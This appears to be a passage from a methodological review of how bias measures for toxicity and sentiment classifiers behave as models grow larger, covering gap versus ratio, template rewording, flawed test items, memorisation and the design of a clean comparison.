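| Invented example | Smaller model | Larger model |
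|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, group named | 12% | 4% |
| False positive rate, no group named | 3% | 0.5% |
| Gap | 9 points | 3.5 points |
| Ratio | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The gap fell by more than half, which supports the first view, but the ratio doubled, which supports the second.

### Gap or ratio

If b is the false positive rate for comments that name no group and r is the ratio, then

gap = b × (r − 1)

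This gives 3 × 3 = 9 points for the smaller model and 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 points for the larger one. The gap shrinks whenever b falls by a larger factor than r − 1 rises. Halving both of the smaller model's error rates, to 6% and 1.5%, would halve the gap to 4.5 points and leave the ratio at 4.

The gap measures the extra harm to people who write about the group. Someone who posts 100 harmless comments naming the group can expect the smaller model to flag 12, which is 9 more than if the comments had named no group. The larger model would flag 4, which is 3.5 more than if they had named no group. This person is better off with the larger model regardless of the ratio, so the gap is the better guide for a site choosing between the models.

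The ratio measures how unevenly the remaining errors are distributed. Suppose a site receives a million harmless comments a day and 10,000 of them name the group. The smaller model wrongly flags 1,200 of those and 29,700 others, while the larger one flags 400 and 4,950. Comments naming the group make up 1% of the harmless comments, but their share of the wrong flags rises from 3.9% with the smaller model to 7.5% with the larger one. The ratio is useful to a developer looking for the cause of the errors, because a high one suggests that the model still treats the group's name as a sign of toxicity.

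Neither figure shows how many people are affected. If a model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts about a group and 0.01% of others, the gap is only 0.09 percentage points. On a platform with 50 million harmless posts a day about that group, that gap adds 45,000 wrong flags a day.

The ratio also depends on whether a tester counts errors or correct decisions. The smaller model correctly leaves unflagged 88% of the harmless comments that name the group and 97% of the other harmless comments, a ratio of 0.91. For the larger model the shares are 96% and 99.5%, a ratio of 0.96. By this count the larger model is closer to equal treatment. Each model's gap in percentage points is the same whether the tester counts errors or correct decisions.

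Ratios of rare errors are also hard to measure. In a test with 1,000 harmless comments of each kind, an error rate of 0.5% means five errors. Three errors instead of five would raise the ratio from 8 to 13, and seven would lower it to below 6. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 8 runs from about 3 to 20, so the tester could not be confident that the ratio had risen from 4, although the fall in the gap would be clear.

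### Measures that improve with accuracy

The gap between two error rates cannot exceed the higher rate, so it must be small when both rates are low. This is partly why Ali and colleagues expect larger models to have smaller gaps. People whose comments stay up do benefit, but a smaller gap does not show that the model relies less on identity terms.

Some counterfactual tests have the same property. Wang and Song gave their four language models 2,438 pairs of film reviews, each made up of an original and a version in which crowdworkers had changed a few words to reverse the sentiment. DeepSeek's model classified 95.5% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the edited ones correctly. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right in 0.955 × 0.920 = 87.9% of pairs. The actual figure was 87.7%. On HateCheck's pairs, the share with both answers right was also within a percentage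 point of the figure predicted this way. This share therefore mostly reflects the model's accuracy. If accuracy rose from 90% to 98% on both versions, the predicted share would rise from 81% to 96%, even though the errors remained unrelated.

Small models can also look prejudiced because they misread sentences. A model's answer in Winogender can change after a pronoun swap for reasons other than a stereotype. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* that the model may link "she" to whichever person is mentioned nearby, or may have learned some other quirk of grammar. A larger model that reads better will make fewer of these mistakes and get a better bias score, even if its stereotypes are just as strong. This may partly explain why Tal and colleagues found that larger models made fewer gender errors, but that a larger share of those errors were stereotyped.

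### When measures rank the same models differently

Nanda and colleagues separate measures that tend to rise with overall accuracy, such as Subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC, from measures that do not, such as the Negative AEG, which compares only harmless texts. Even a useless classifier that gave every comment a random score would have a perfect Negative AEG of 0.

In an experiment with human and machine-made labels, which classifiers were least biased depended on the metric. Classifiers that had a final round of training on human labels were the least biased by Subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC, and they also had the highest overall AUC. By Negative AEG, the classifier trained only on human labels was the least biased.

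The differences in Negative AEG were very small, but the rankings held when the researchers repeated the experiment with better machine-made labels. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the final round of training did well on the AUC measures because it made the classifiers more accurate, not less biased. In a comparison of model sizes that uses only the AUC measures, better scores could likewise reflect greater accuracy rather than less bias.

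The method used to combine two gaps into one figure can also reverse a conclusion. For equalized odds, Baldini and colleagues use the larger of the two gaps, while other researchers take the average. If a small model has gaps of 5 and 9 points and a large one has gaps of 0 and 10, the larger gap rises from 9 to 10 points, but the average falls from 7 to 5.

A total bias score over several kinds of identity depends on how many test items each kind has. Zhang and colleagues warn that the StereoSet test covers some kinds far more than others. A model that improves on the kinds with the most items can appear fairer overall while remaining biased on the others.

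For prompted models, the measured gap depends heavily on how a tester treats answers such as "prefer not to answer". Marcuzzi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B which of two people should get an advantage, such as a job. When it had to choose, its preference for one gender was 77 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When it could decline, it did so 92% of the time, and its preference in the remaining answers was 33 points. Counting refusals as no preference, the average across all answers was roughly 3 points.

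All three figures come from the same model and the same questions. The 77-point figure is relevant to a company that forces the model to choose, while the 3-point figure is relevant to a company that sends undecided cases to a person. If larger models decline to choose more often, their bias may fall on one of these measures and rise on another.

### Rewording the test sentences

Even with one model and one measure, the result can depend on how the test sentences are phrased. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took seven sentiment templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus and wrote 40 new versions with much the same meaning. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". Language-processing experts reviewed the new versions. The researchers then tested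 a RoBERTa classifier for a significant difference between sentences about men and women.

The verdict changed for 13 of the 40 new versions. Nine showed no significant difference where the original had favoured men, and three favoured men where the original had shown no significant difference. Only one switched from favouring men to favouring women. Some of the 13 changes may therefore be small shifts across the threshold for statistical significance. For two of the seven templates, the verdict was the same in every version.

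The toxicity results changed more. The researchers reworded five of Jigsaw's templates in 43 ways and tested a RoBERTa classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. They added up the gaps between each identity term's error rate and the overall error rate.

| Templates | False positive gaps, original | False positive gaps, reworded | False negative gaps, original | False negative gaps, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
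| All five | 7.69 | 5.78 | 1.22 | 2.77 |
| One of the smaller templates | 3.71 | 1.66 | 1.91 | 3.42 |

Overall, rewording reduced the false positive gaps by 25% and raised the false negative gaps by 127%. These figures depend heavily on a single template, "[name] is a/an [adjective] [identity]", which produced about 95% of the test sentences, so even tens of thousands of template sentences can contain very little variety. On the smaller template, rewording would change which error a developer concluded was more unequal, from false positives to false negatives.

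Selvam and colleagues found that rewording a bias test changes some models' scores more than others, which can change which model seems less biased. They made small changes to Winogender, such as adding a clause or an adjective, and tested five models. In the original wording, SpanBERT seemed less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA. With an adjective before the occupation, as in "the cruel engineer", SpanBERT seemed more biased.

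They also altered a test of whether a model assumes that, for example, a doctor is a man. Changing verbs such as "bought" to "did not buy" cut one older model's measured bias from 41.6 to 13.4 and changed its rank relative to RoBERTa base. When they drew 100 random samples, each a tenth of the occupation list, the scores of three models overlapped so much that their order changed from sample to sample.

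Neither of these tests involves toxicity or sentiment, and the models that swapped ranks differ in design and training as well as size. Two sizes of one model may respond more similarly to rewording. Still, a comparison of sizes that uses one set of templates needs to be checked with other wording, especially if the differences are as small as those Jentzsch and Turan found.

### Faulty items and familiar tests

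Some test items are flawed. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four bias benchmarks. According to Seshadri and colleagues, it found unstated assumptions, ambiguities, inconsistencies and a lack of clarity about what some items measured. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "Asians are good at math", which some readers would call a harmful stereotype and others a neutral or positive remark.

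Faulty test items affect some models more than others. If a test requires the same score for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", a model that recognises the first as an insult will fail, while one that misses the insult will pass. When larger models understand more of these sentences, such a test can make them look more biased even though their answers are better.

Old public tests such as HateCheck have the opposite problem, because recent models may have seen the sentences and their correct labels during pretraining. Larger models can memorise more text, so this exposure could help a large model more than a small one pretrained on the same pages, and it would look as if size had reduced the bias.

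Marcuzzi and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own tests. They expect it to affect their main result less, because they ask the same model about the same material in two formats. It may still affect their comparison of model sizes.

A high score on an old test does not prove that a model memorised it. A researcher could check for memorisation by writing new versions of the test sentences and comparing scores. If the larger model did much better than the smaller one on the published sentences but not on the new ones, memorisation would be a likely explanation.

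### What a clean test of model size would need

To show that the number of parameters changes the identity gap, researchers would have to keep everything else as similar as possible:

- **Models:** several sizes from one family, with the same pretraining text and either the same post-training or none.
- **Repeats:** several fine-tuning runs for each size, since Baldini and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same model. For prompted models, the researchers should vary the prompt. Marcuzzi and colleagues tried 54 combinations of wording and order for some of their tests.
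- **Texts:** new matched sentences that differ only in the identity term, in varied wording, and natural comments alongside them.
- **Results:** false positive and false negative rates for each group, the gap and the ratio, and the number of errors behind them.

Borkan and colleagues warn that the threshold also needs care. If two models both use a threshold of 0.5 and one flags far more texts about every group, their gaps will differ for that reason alone. Researchers could instead set each model's threshold so that both models wrongly flag the same share of harmless texts overall.

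The table compares some of the main studies with this list.

| Study | Does mainly size differ? | Repeats | Texts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Yes, four sizes of BERT | None given | Templates | False positives |
| Jentzsch and Turan | Yes, within three families | One run each | Real film reviews with gendered words swapped | Difference in sentiment score |
| Tal and colleagues | Yes, within three families | None given | Matched sentences | Gender errors, not toxicity |
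| Baldini and colleagues | No, 14 models of mixed design | 11 runs each | Natural comments | The larger of two gaps |
| *Scaling Language Models* | Group results for one size only | One model | Natural comments | Signs of both errors |
| Marcuzzi and colleagues | No, 12 models from several families | 25 answers per prompt | Matched questions and sentences | Preferences, not toxicity labels |
| *Navigating the digital spectrum* | Partly, two families with possible differences in training | 30 prompts | Natural texts | Both errors, by calculation |
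| Wang and Song | No comparison of sizes | One answer per sentence | Matched templates | Both errors |

No study meets every requirement. Among the toxicity studies, Ali and colleagues best isolated the effect of model size but used only templates. Baldini and colleagues used natural comments, but the models they compared differed in much more than size.

Jentzsch and Turan avoided choosing between natural and matched texts by swapping words in reviews that people had written. Researchers could do the same with toxic and harmless comments if people checked whether both versions still deserved the same label.

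None of these studies reports the gap and the ratio together. Readers could calculate both if papers reported each group's error rates and the number of texts each rate is based on.
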